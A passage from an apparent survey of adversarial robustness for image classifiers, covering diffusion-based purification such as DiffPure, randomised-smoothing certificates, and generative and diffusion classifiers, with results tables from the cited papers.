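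The transfer test is good evidence that DiffPure removes perturbations designed without regard to the purifier. Adversarial examples that reduced the bare classifier's accuracy to 0% had no measurable effect on DiffPure. But the same defence fails on half its images when the attacker takes the purifier into account, so some perturbations must survive purification.

A simple case shows which ones. Nie and colleagues worked out the reverse process exactly for data that follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_0^2$, as part of their check on the adjoint method. Combining their formula with the forward step gives the share of a perturbation that survives purification:

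$$\frac{\alpha\,\sigma_0^2}{1 - \alpha + \alpha\,\sigma_0^2}.$$

An image has many directions in which it can vary, and $\sigma_0^2$ is different for each. With $t^* = 0.1$ and pixels from −1 to 1:

| Variance of natural images in this direction | Share of the perturbation left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 46% |
| 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.001 | 0.9% |

The purifier shrinks the kinds of change that are rare in natural images and mostly keeps the common ones. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so most of the variance lies in broad, smooth patterns and little in fine grain. The purifier therefore nearly erases an ordinary attack that looks like fine noise. An attacker who differentiates through the purifier learns to put the perturbation into patterns it keeps.

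In this example, removal and compression are the same thing, since any two inputs that differ in a low-variance direction end up nearly identical. The example also explains the puzzle of the 52 nats. The perturbation is still detectable in the noisy image, but the denoiser discards most of it because it doesn't look like part of a photograph. Real images are not Gaussian, so the percentages are only illustrative.

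Randomness is harder to assess. Nie and colleagues gave it much of the credit, because accuracy dropped from 70.64% to 39.86% when they made the reverse process deterministic. However, this comparison used the adjoint attack, which was especially weak against the random version. Li and colleagues repeated it with exact gradients. They compared DDPM, which adds fresh noise at every reverse step, with DDIM, which adds none:

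| Reverse steps | DDPM, robust | DDIM, robust | DDPM, clean | DDIM, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.83% | 41.21% | 90.49% | 93.50% |
| 10 | 41.02% | 41.02% | 84.77% | 92.18% |
| 5 | 31.25% | 42.16% | 68.75% | 92.38% |
| 1 | – | 41.41% | 17.58% | 91.80% |

The gap has shrunk from 31 points to 5, and DDIM is as robust with one step as with a hundred. Noise in the reverse process therefore contributes little to robustness. Both versions still add random noise at the start, and the experiment does not measure the effect of that noise.

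*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), by Liu and colleagues, tests the effect of randomness as a whole with an attack that fixes the random draws. This makes the purifier deterministic, so the attacker can tailor the perturbation to it. Liu and colleagues argue that randomness is the main source of the robustness. Their attacker knows the values of the draws, while the usual threat model lets the attacker know only their distribution. The attack is useful for finding where the robustness comes from, but its results should not replace the 46%.

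Compression and randomness can both contribute to the protection. In the Gaussian example, fixing the random draws doesn't change the compression, so the accuracy that remains under that attack roughly measures the effect of compression, and the rest is due to randomness. Randomness also gives real protection as long as the attacker can't predict the draws, but repeated submissions weaken this part of the protection.

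### Attacks outside the 8/255 budget

Nie and colleagues presented robustness to unfamiliar attacks as DiffPure's main advantage. Adversarial training trains a network against one kind of perturbation, while the diffusion model is trained without any attacks. They tested this on a ResNet-50 with three threat models: the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget, an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 (twice the usual size), and StAdv, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

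| Defence | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on $\ell_\infty$ | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on $\ell_2$ | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

The last row comes from the defenders' own evaluation, which used adjoint gradients, and comparable $\ell_\infty$ figures later fell by about 24 points. The pattern may still hold, because DiffPure would need to lose 50 points on $\ell_2$ and StAdv to do as badly there as a network trained only on $\ell_\infty$. At the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, though, the evidence is mixed. DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 78.58% to 64.06%, while Lee and Kim's attack left it at 79.45%, so their attack was not the strongest available for that threat model.

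Low-frequency attacks make broad, smooth changes to an image. The Gaussian example suggests that a purifier will keep most of these changes, because photographs vary in the same way. DiffBreak, a set of attacks on diffusion purification, includes a low-frequency attack. In tests published with TARO, a competing defence, this attack reduced the accuracy of DiffPure-EDM, a version of DiffPure, to 0.0%. That result does not replace the 46% figure, because the attack isn't limited to changes of 8/255. As with the unrestricted attacks described earlier, the result's significance depends on whether people would still give the altered images their original labels.

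### Attempts to improve on DiffPure

Lee and Kim used their findings to design a stronger purifier. It cleans each image eight times, using little noise at first and more later, and takes a vote over ten runs. In their own tests, it reached 55.82% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10, 9 points higher than DiffPure. Adversarially trained networks of that size reached about 66% under PGD.

The true figure may be lower because the attack used a 7-step surrogate to approximate the 470 denoising steps in one pass through the eight cleanings. Lee and Kim tried six surrogates and reported the most damaging one, but a surrogate that was too coarse had overstated DiffPure's robustness by 16 points. On ImageNet, Lee and Kim's method scored 42.15% after an attack of only 20 iterations, compared with 39.11% for adversarial training.

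Li and colleagues changed the diffusion model itself. They point out that DiffPure relies on noisy clean images and noisy attacked images being nearly the same, which the 52 nats also call into question. Their model, ADBM, learns to go directly from noisy attacked images to clean ones. During training, an attack supplies a perturbation $\epsilon_a$ for each clean image $x_0$, and the network receives

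$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\Big(x_0 + \frac{r_t}{r_T}\,\epsilon_a\Big) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad r_t = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t},$$

where $T$ is the step at which purification starts and $r_t$ compares the strength of the noise with that of the image. At step $T$ the perturbation enters in full, as it does in a real attacked image, and its share falls to zero at $t = 0$. The network has to predict the Gaussian noise plus a multiple of $\epsilon_a$, so it learns to subtract both. An ordinary diffusion model can serve as the starting point, which saves most of the training.

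In their own evaluation, Li and colleagues found ADBM on average 4.4 points more robust than DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with similar clean accuracy. The gain is modest but more believable than DiffPure's original figures, because it was measured with the method that had lowered DiffPure's score to 45.83%. ADBM lacks part of DiffPure's appeal because, like APE-GAN, it trains on attacked images. Its advantage could depend on which attacks are used in training, although Li and colleagues report that it handles unfamiliar ones much better than adversarial training does.

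Nie and colleagues also suggested putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier, and reported that the combination was more robust than either part. Using surrogate gradients, Lee and Kim found that adding purification made such classifiers less robust. One adversarially trained network had 69.03% robust accuracy alone, 58.24% with purification at $t^* = 0.1$, and 52.97% at $t^* = 0.2$. A second, trained with TRADES, fell from 55.32% to 54.02% and then 51.52%.

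## Guarantees from denoising

DiffPure's accuracy under attack fell from about 71% to 46% as attacks improved, and no proof rules out a further fall. Denoising can also support a guarantee against every attack within a stated distance, through randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the majority answer. Its certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a proof that no perturbation within that distance changes the answer.

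### Randomised smoothing

Take any classifier $f$. Its smoothed version $g$ returns the class that $f$ most often gives to copies of an image with added Gaussian noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big[f(x+\epsilon) = c\big], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose $f$ gives the top class to noisy copies of $x$ with probability at least $p$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ then gives the same answer everywhere within the $\ell_2$ radius

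$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

An attacker who moves the image by $\delta$ also moves every noisy copy by $\delta$. Among all classifiers with the same vote share $p$, the one whose vote share falls the most has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Its vote share falls to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

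With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.326 \approx 0.58$. A perturbation of length 0.5, the usual $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10, could lower the vote share to 63% at worst, which is still a majority.

Nobody can compute the vote share of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how often that class appears.
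3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound $p$ that exceeds the true probability at most once in 1,000 times.
4. If $p$ is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

The formula gives a radius of zero at $p = 0.5$ and a negative one below that, so the method abstains, which counts against certified accuracy. This rule is cautious, because a class with 45% of the votes may still be well ahead of every other class. A more general version of the theorem also uses the runner-up's share, and would certify a radius of 0.14 in this case if that share were at most 10%.

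The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is only 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed $3.81\sigma$, or 0.95 at $\sigma = 0.25$. A million copies would raise that to 1.09. Larger radii therefore need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

### A denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier

The theorem holds for any $f$, but the radius is large only if $f$ recognises noisy images. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14, which is 24 times the radius in the example. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on noisy images.

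Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left the classifier alone and put a denoiser $D$ in front of it, so that $f(D(x+\epsilon))$ takes the place of $f(x+\epsilon)$. They got the best results from denoisers trained to preserve the classifier's original answer, even though these left strange artefacts in the pictures. They trained them either with the classifier's own gradients or with those of substitute networks:

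| Certified accuracy | No denoiser | Denoiser, substitute gradients | Denoiser, true gradients | Classifier trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | 7% | 45% | 56% | 59% |
| ImageNet, radius 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 52% |

Gradients from a substitute model are enough to protect a classifier that the defender can only query. Salman and colleagues certified predictions of four commercial image services, including Google's and Amazon's, on 100 images. They could afford only 100 noisy copies per image, which limits the certified radius to about 0.38 at a failure probability of 0.001.

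### Why errors in the model cannot invalidate the proof

Here the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender sampled from a known distribution and added, whereas earlier purifiers had to remove a perturbation that the attacker chose.

The theorem treats the denoiser and the classifier as a single function, and does not assume that this function is accurate, smooth or even deterministic. If a diffusion model turns so many noisy trucks into ships that the vote share for "truck" drops from 0.99 to 0.75, the radius shrinks from 0.58 to 0.17, but the guarantee still holds within 0.17. If most of the noisy trucks become ships, the procedure may certify "ship". That certificate is also valid, but certified accuracy counts the image as an error. A denoiser that turned every input into the same grey picture would give every image the largest possible radius, but its certified accuracy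 would be about 10% on ten equally common classes.

Obfuscated gradients cannot inflate these figures either, because the calculation does not involve an attack. The guarantee holds only if the defender adds the stated noise, and it covers the complete smoothed system, not the original classifier alone.

### Diffusion denoised smoothing

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level, but a single diffusion model already handles all of them. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used published diffusion models and classifiers without retraining either.

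Their one adjustment matches the two kinds of noise. Smoothing uses $x + \sigma\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ now standard Gaussian noise, while a diffusion model expects $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. Dividing the second expression by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ shows that they agree when

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}.$$

The defender finds the time step $t$ that satisfies this equation, and then treats each copy as follows:

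1. Add Gaussian noise to the image and multiply the result by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$.
2. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
3. Classify the estimate and record the vote.

A $\sigma$ of 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1 becomes 0.5 on the diffusion model's scale from −1 to 1, so $\bar\alpha_t = 1/(1+0.5^2) = 0.8$. The image keeps 89% of its contrast, about as much as DiffPure leaves at $t^* = 0.15$.

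For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with BEiT-large, a classifier with 88.6% ordinary accuracy. They certified 1,000 images with 10,000 noisy copies each. The last column gives the best earlier result they list:

| Radius | $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 57.0% |
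| 1.0 | 0.5 | 77.1% | 54.3% | 44.6% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 77.1% | 38.1% | 39.8% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 60.0% | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 60.0% | 13.1% | 23.4% |

The gain of 14 points at radius 0.5 is large. Carlini and colleagues claim the best results up to radius 2, but in their own table earlier methods were slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. The rows describe three different classifiers. With $\sigma = 0.25$, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is zero, because 10,000 copies cannot certify a radius above 0.80 at that noise level. With $\sigma = 1.0$, certified accuracy is only 50.0% at radius 0.5.

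On CIFAR-10 they used a diffusion model of 50 million parameters and 100,000 copies of every test image. Their main classifier was a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs. They also tried fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images, both for the ViT and for a Wide ResNet that had seen only CIFAR-10:

| Radius | ViT, unchanged | ViT, fine-tuned | Wide ResNet, fine-tuned | Best earlier |
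|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76.7% | 79.3% | 76.7% | 74.9% |
| 0.5 | 63.0% | 65.5% | 63.8% | 63.4% |
| 0.75 | 45.3% | 48.7% | 49.5% | 52.4% |
| 1.0 | 32.1% | 35.5% | 36.4% | 39.8% |

Without fine-tuning, the Wide ResNet reached only 55.7% at radius 0.5. Fine-tuning made up the difference, so the extra photographs are not essential. The 63.8% is a lower bound on robust accuracy. It nearly equals DiffPure's 64.06% accuracy under attack at the same $\ell_2$ budget, which is only an upper bound.

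### One denoising step or many

A diffusion model normally removes noise over many steps, which produces sharper images. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were less accurate on these images than on the blurry output of a single step. The first step has access to all the information about the original image that survived the noise. Each later step of the usual sampler adds fresh noise, which can only destroy some of that information, and the model fills the gaps with invented details that may belong to another class.

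*DiffSmooth* (2023) shows that one-shot denoising approximates the mean of the images that the full process would generate, which is why its output is blurry. Suppose a noisy image is 70% likely to show a cat and 30% likely to show a dog. The full process generates a dog about 30% of the time, so "cat" gets 70% of the votes and the radius is $0.52\sigma$. The mean image looks more like a cat, and a classifier may label it "cat" nearly every time.

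The fresh noise seems to do more harm than the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic sampler that runs the diffusion model 35 times per image. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the Wide ResNet labelled 73.0% of the resulting images correctly, compared with 64.0% after one step. The ViT improved less, from 71.6% to 73.1%. These figures are accuracies on denoised images, not certified accuracies, and certification would require 35 times as many calls to the diffusion model.

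Training diffusion models on a wide range of noise levels also helps. When Carlini and colleagues trained a denoiser only on noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ and tested it at that level, the ViT classified its output with 60.1% accuracy. Accuracy was 72.3% with a diffusion model trained on the full range.

### Certified diffusion classifiers

A diffusion model can also replace the classifier, by choosing the class under which it best reconstructs the image from noise. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) first derives a limit on how quickly such a classifier's output can change. This limit gives a certificate without voting, but the certified radius cannot exceed 0.39 and averaged only 0.156.

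They got larger radii by combining the classifier with randomised smoothing. The original version expects clean images, so they derived a new one that estimates how probable a noisy image is under each class. Nothing has to pass a denoised picture to a separate network that might misread it. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, with 10,000 noisy copies each, the certified accuracies were:

| Radius | Diffusion classifier | Fine-tuned ViT of Carlini and colleagues |
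|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2% | 79.3% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 65.5% |
| 0.75 | 54.5% | 48.7% |
| 1.0 | 38.2% | 35.5% |

Sampling error on 512 images is about 2 points, so the lead is convincing at radii 0.5 and 0.75 but less so at the other two. Chen and colleagues used no extra photographs and only a tenth as many noisy copies, which puts their method at a disadvantage.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. For each noisy copy, the classifier tests every class at up to 1,000 noise levels. With ten classes and 10,000 copies, that is up to 100 million network evaluations per image (the paper reports a billion), compared with 100,000 for the method of Carlini and colleagues. Chen and colleagues reduced the computation by reusing the same noisy samples for all classes and quickly discarding unlikely classes. They could then certify ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with 38.3%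 certified accuracy at radius 0.5. This figure is not comparable with the 71.1% on full-size images, because a given radius allows larger changes per pixel in a smaller picture.

### Results from 2025

Two papers from late 2025 report further gains by changing different parts of the system. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, worked on the classifier. If the diffusion model estimates the noise $\epsilon$ as $\hat\epsilon$, one-step denoising returns

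$$\hat x = x + \sigma(\epsilon - \hat\epsilon),$$

so the classifier sees the clean image plus an error that tends to grow with the noise level. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for noise that makes the classifier fail after denoising, using steps like those of PGD, and train the classifier on the results. They claim the best certified accuracy to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for $\ell_2$ perturbations.

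*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses $\sigma$ separately for each image, since some images tolerate much more noise than others. But an attacker might change the choice of $\sigma$, and a certificate computed for one noise level doesn't apply to another. A second smoothed classifier therefore picks $\sigma$ and certifies that its choice stays the same within some radius $R_\sigma$. If the certificate for the image's class has radius $R_c$, the whole system is certified within radius $\min(R_\sigma, R_c)$, and the two failure probabilities add up.

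Sun and colleagues report relative gains in accuracy over earlier methods that vary the noise. The gains were 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% on CIFAR-10 at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, and 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% on ImageNet at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. A relative gain of 20% would raise an accuracy of 40% to 48%. At test time, the system needs about 60% more computation than standard randomised smoothing.

### Small radii, abstentions and cost

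These certificates give little protection against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. A perturbation that changes each of $d$ values by at most $r$ can have an $\ell_2$ length of $r\sqrt d$, so an $\ell_2$ radius of $R$ guarantees robustness only up to $r = R/\sqrt d$. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 covers changes of 2.3 levels out of 255, and the standard budget of 8 levels would require a radius of 1.74. On ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 0.5 covers a third of one level, and a radius of 3.0 covers only 2 levels. The classifier may resist larger changes, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote share alone cannot certify any perturbation longer than $R$.

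An attacker may also be able to make the system abstain. Within the certified radius, the correct class keeps its majority, but a perturbation can reduce that majority to just over one half. A vote among a limited number of copies will then often be too close to identify the majority class reliably. The certificate rules out a changed answer but not an abstention, which matters if abstaining is itself harmful. On unattacked ImageNet images, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

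A failure probability of 0.001 applies to each image, so up to about 10 of every 10,000 certificates may be wrong on average. Lowering this probability reduces certified accuracy only slightly.

The number of copies is harder to reduce. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 copies per second on an A100 graphics card, or about two minutes to certify one image. Their ImageNet models took 1.5 seconds per copy, or about four hours for 10,000 copies. A defender who needs only the predicted class and not the certified radius can use far fewer copies.

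## Classifying with a generative model

Most of the purifiers and smoothed classifiers described so far pass a cleaned image to a separate network that assigns the label. A generative classifier assigns the label itself, by learning what the images of each class look like and choosing the class under which the input is most probable. On CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255, reported robust accuracies for these classifiers range from 0% to about 80%.

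### From class likelihoods to a label

Suppose a generative model assigns image $x$ the probability $p(x|y)$ under class $y$. Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a probability for each label:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{\sum_k p(x|k)\,p(k)}.$$

If all classes are equally common, $p(y)$ cancels and the answer is the class with the highest $p(x|y)$.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) explain why a generative classifier might resist attacks in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* An ordinary classifier can use any pattern that separates the training classes, however faint. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, and the likelihood $p(x|y)$ should fall as the image moves away from the manifold of class $y$. If an attack pushes a picture of a cat off the manifold of cats without bringing it near the manifold of dogs, "cat" should remain the more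 likely label.

The weak point is that only the difference between class likelihoods affects the label:

$$\log\frac{p(y_1|x)}{p(y_2|x)} = \log p(x|y_1) - \log p(x|y_2).$$

A perturbation can make an image a billion times less probable under every class without changing the predicted class. It can also change the prediction by lowering one class's likelihood slightly more than another's.

Even a perfectly accurate model can be fragile. Take two classes, $+$ and $-$, and images with two independent, normally distributed pixels. The first has mean $\pm 0.5$, depending on the class, and standard deviation 0.25. The second has mean $\pm 0.02$ and standard deviation 0.005. The log-likelihood ratio is then

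$$\log\frac{p(x|+)}{p(x|-)} = \sum_i \frac{2\mu_i x_i}{\sigma_i^2} = 16\,x_1 + 1600\,x_2.$$

The faint second pixel gets 100 times the weight of the first because it varies so little within each class. For an average image of class $+$, the ratio is $8 + 32 = 40$. An attacker who lowers both pixels by 8/255 reduces the first term by about 0.5 and the second by about 50, so the ratio falls to about $-11$ and the label changes. Adversarial training would have removed the second pixel's weight, but classifying by Bayes' rule keeps it because that pixel is the best evidence on clean images.

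The attacked image is still improbable under both classes. Its second pixel is about 6 standard deviations from the mean of class $+$, and its first pixel is nearly 4 from the mean of class $-$. A detector that rejects images with low likelihood might therefore catch it, although such detectors often fail.

### Deep Bayes classifiers

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma built classifiers of this kind from VAEs and called them deep Bayes. A VAE has no exact $p(x|y)$, so they drew ten latent codes from the encoder for each class and averaged:

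$$\log p(x,y) \approx \log \frac{1}{10}\sum_{s=1}^{10}\frac{p(x, z_s, y)}{q(z_s|x,y)}, \qquad z_s \sim q(z|x,y).$$

"Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?" compared several ways of connecting an image $x$, a latent code $z$ and a label $y$. The most robust design, GBZ, generates the code first and then derives both the image and the label from it, so that $p(x,z,y) = p(z)\,p(y|z)\,p(x|z)$.

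The experiments used MNIST and a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with only airplanes and frogs. The fully generative models scored over 98% on clean MNIST digits and over 90% on airplanes and frogs, but two of the designs scored below 50% on clean images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The experiments on the full dataset therefore modelled features from VGG16, an ordinary classifier, instead of pixels, which raised clean accuracy to about 90%.

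GBZ kept 30.78% accuracy on MNIST under PGD with budgets up to 0.3, and 65.63% on airplanes and frogs with budgets up to 0.1. A version of PGD that adds momentum to its steps cut these figures to 4.97% and 37.60%. The 37.60% is worse than chance, since guessing between two classes gives 50%. The gap between such similar attacks suggests that plain PGD was searching poorly for adversarial examples.

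Li, Bradshaw and Sharma argued that obfuscated gradients were unlikely to explain the robustness of their generative classifiers, because black-box attacks succeeded less often than white-box ones. On MNIST, the classifier GBZ had 66.75% accuracy on adversarial images made by running PGD on a substitute network. The researchers did not claim that the classifiers would withstand every attack.

They also used the class likelihoods to detect attacks. Their detectors rejected images with a low $p(x)$, images with a low joint probability for the predicted label, and images whose label probabilities looked unusual for that label. In the main tests, the attacker did not know about the detectors. An attack they designed against both the classifier and the detectors evaded detection more often but fooled the classifier less often.

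### One term decides the label

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke GBZ and twelve other defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The defences' designers had already tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks. One warning sign was that the original attacks did not reduce GBZ's accuracy on MNIST to zero even at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to erase almost any digit.

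GBZ's score for a class combines four terms: the error in reconstructing the image, the error in predicting the label from the code, and two terms for the probability of the code. Tramèr and colleagues compared these terms across classes and found that only the label error affected the classification, because the other three were nearly the same for every class.

GBZ's design helps explain this, because its image decoder receives the code but not the label. The class can therefore affect the reconstruction only through the encoder. In practice, the classification came from a small network that predicts labels from codes, much as in an ordinary classifier.

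Tramèr and colleagues therefore ran PGD on the label error alone, averaging over 100 latent codes instead of 10. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The detector caught only 20% of the MNIST attacks and 10% of the CIFAR-10 ones, although the attack was not designed to evade it.

For CIFAR-10 they then found an even simpler attack. They chose a clean image $x_t$ of another class and minimised

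$$\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

where $\Phi$ stands for the VGG features. Once the features match, everything computed from them matches too, including the statistics that the detector checks. This attack fooled the classifier and the detector together on every image.

On MNIST, each attack succeeded about 90% of the time over the classifier's random draws. GBZ also mislabelled clean digits at random in 5% to 10% of attempts, so an attacker could submit the same digit until GBZ mislabelled it. With the random draws fixed, the attack succeeded on every MNIST image.

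### Analysis by synthesis on MNIST

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) used VAEs in a way that this attack does not directly address. Its method, analysis by synthesis, learns a separate distribution of images for each digit. To classify an input, it searches for the latent code that best explains the input under each digit's distribution, then compares the results to choose a label. The search resembles Defense-GAN's, but no separate classifier follows it.

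Schott and colleagues derived bounds on the robustness of their model. A simplified classifier shows how such a bound can arise. Let $d_y(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest image that the model of class $y$ can generate, and let the classifier return the class with the smallest distance. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation $\delta$ changes each distance by at most $\|\delta\|_2$. The answer $y$ therefore cannot change as long as

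$$\|\delta\|_2 < \tfrac12\Big(\min_{k \neq y} d_k(x) - d_y(x)\Big).$$

If an image of a seven is 2 away from the nearest generated seven and 5 away from the nearest generated image of any other digit, no perturbation shorter than 1.5 can change its label. This guarantee requires finding the exact nearest images, which a gradient search may miss. It is also weak when the distances to different classes are similar. If a photograph of a frog is 10.0 away from the nearest generated frog and 10.2 from the nearest generated cat, the guaranteed radius is only 0.1.

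Schott and colleagues tested their model with gradient-based, transfer and query-based attacks, and with one they designed specifically for it. They reported the best robustness on MNIST at the time for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and for attacks that limit the number of changed pixels. Most successful attacks changed the digit towards a shape that people would also find ambiguous, which is how a robust classifier should fail. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether their attacks on deep Bayes would also work against this model.

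Classification was slow even on these small images. According to Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, it took thousands of random codes and tens of optimisation steps for every combination of image and class.

### Why likelihood training neglects the label

Generative classifiers did much worse on photographs than on digits. Fetaya and colleagues (2020) traced part of the problem to the training objective. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) summarises their argument that a model trained to maximise likelihood may make too little use of the class label.

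Training for likelihood gives a generative model little incentive to use the class label. A PixelCNN needs about 3 bits per value to encode a CIFAR-10 photograph, or 9,216 bits in total. Knowing which of the ten equally common classes the photograph belongs to reduces this by at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits on average. A model that ignores the label can therefore come within 0.04% of the best possible log-likelihood, even though its accuracy as a classifier is 10%.

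Small modelling errors matter for the same reason. Suppose the model overestimates an image's code length by 10 bits, about 0.1% of the total, under the correct class but not under a wrong one. The odds then shift toward the wrong class by a factor of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000.

Later researchers added a discriminative term to the training loss that rewards a higher likelihood under the correct label than under the others. This improves classification but makes the model worse at generating images. It also makes the model more like the ordinary classifiers whose weaknesses it was supposed to avoid.

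### Joint energy-based models

Joint energy-based models (JEM), which Grathwohl and colleagues introduced in 2019, start from an ordinary classifier. Let $f_y(x)$ be its logit for class $y$. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training does not determine the overall level of the logits. JEM uses that level to represent the probability of the image:

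$$p(x,y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad E(x) = -\log\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}.$$

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the usual softmax. If the logits for three classes are 5, 1 and 0, the first class has a probability of 97.6%. Raising all three logits by 3 leaves that probability unchanged, but it lowers the energy $E(x)$ by 3 and makes the image $e^3 \approx 20$ times as probable.

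Training maximises $\log p(x,y) = \log p(y|x) + \log p(x)$. The first term is the ordinary classification objective. The second is the energy-based objective described earlier, which raises the energy of images drawn from the model by a random walk. Long walks are too slow to run at every update, so training uses short ones. If these miss the lowest-energy regions, training doesn't raise the energy there and can diverge.

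PGD can replace the random walk for generating the images whose energy training must raise. The method then resembles the detectors that Yin and colleagues trained against attacked images, so any robustness could again come from the adversarial training alone.

Learning $p(x)$ alone gives little protection. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that JEM had 92.90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 8.20% robust accuracy at 8/255. In the same tests, a classifier that computed $p(x|y)$ from a score-based model had 95.04% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, which shows that an accurate generative classifier isn't necessarily robust.

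### Diffusion classifiers

A diffusion model that accepts a class label as an extra input can also classify. If the label is right, the model should be slightly better at predicting the noise in a noisy copy of the image. The classifier works as follows:

1. Add noise to the image at many different levels.
2. At each level, have the model predict the noise once for every class label.
3. Average the squared errors for each class over the noise levels.
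4. Return the class with the smallest average.

The procedure follows from the lower bound that diffusion models maximise in training:

$$\log p(x|y) \;\geq\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[w_t\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\|_2^2\Big] + C.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the prediction, $w_t$ weights the noise levels and $C$ is a small constant. Applying softmax to the negative average errors gives label probabilities. These probabilities are exact only if the gap between the two sides is zero for every class, but the gap is never exactly zero.

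Chen and colleagues give a theoretical argument for robustness. They derive the diffusion model with the lowest possible error on a finite set of labelled images and show that its classifier compares an input with weighted averages of the stored images of each class. This classifier had 100% robust accuracy in their tests, but the stored set includes the test images with their correct labels, so the classifier can succeed by matching each attacked image with its original. The result is therefore little evidence of how robust a model would be when classifying new images.

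The trained diffusion classifier had 93.55% clean accuracy and 35.94% robust accuracy at 8/255. The robust accuracy is one of the more trustworthy figures for generative classification because the classifier needs no cleaning step, so AutoAttack can use its gradients directly. It is far above JEM's 8.20%, but only about half of what adversarial training achieves.

Chen and colleagues accidentally found evidence about where the robustness comes from when they changed the network to save time. They modified its last layer to predict the noise for all ten classes at once. Trained in the usual way, this version generated images as well as the original (FID scores of 3.14 and 3.13) but classified only 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its predictions for different classes were nearly identical, as one would expect from Fetaya's argument.

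Chen and colleagues then trained the same network with the cross-entropy loss. Test accuracy rose to 82.48%, but robust accuracy was 0%, and the network could no longer generate recognisable images. The architecture and the random noise at test time therefore do not make a classifier robust by themselves. They suggest that denoising forces the network to learn features that survive noise. Finally, they trained the faster network to copy the predictions of an ordinary diffusion model, which preserved accuracy and robustness.

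### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

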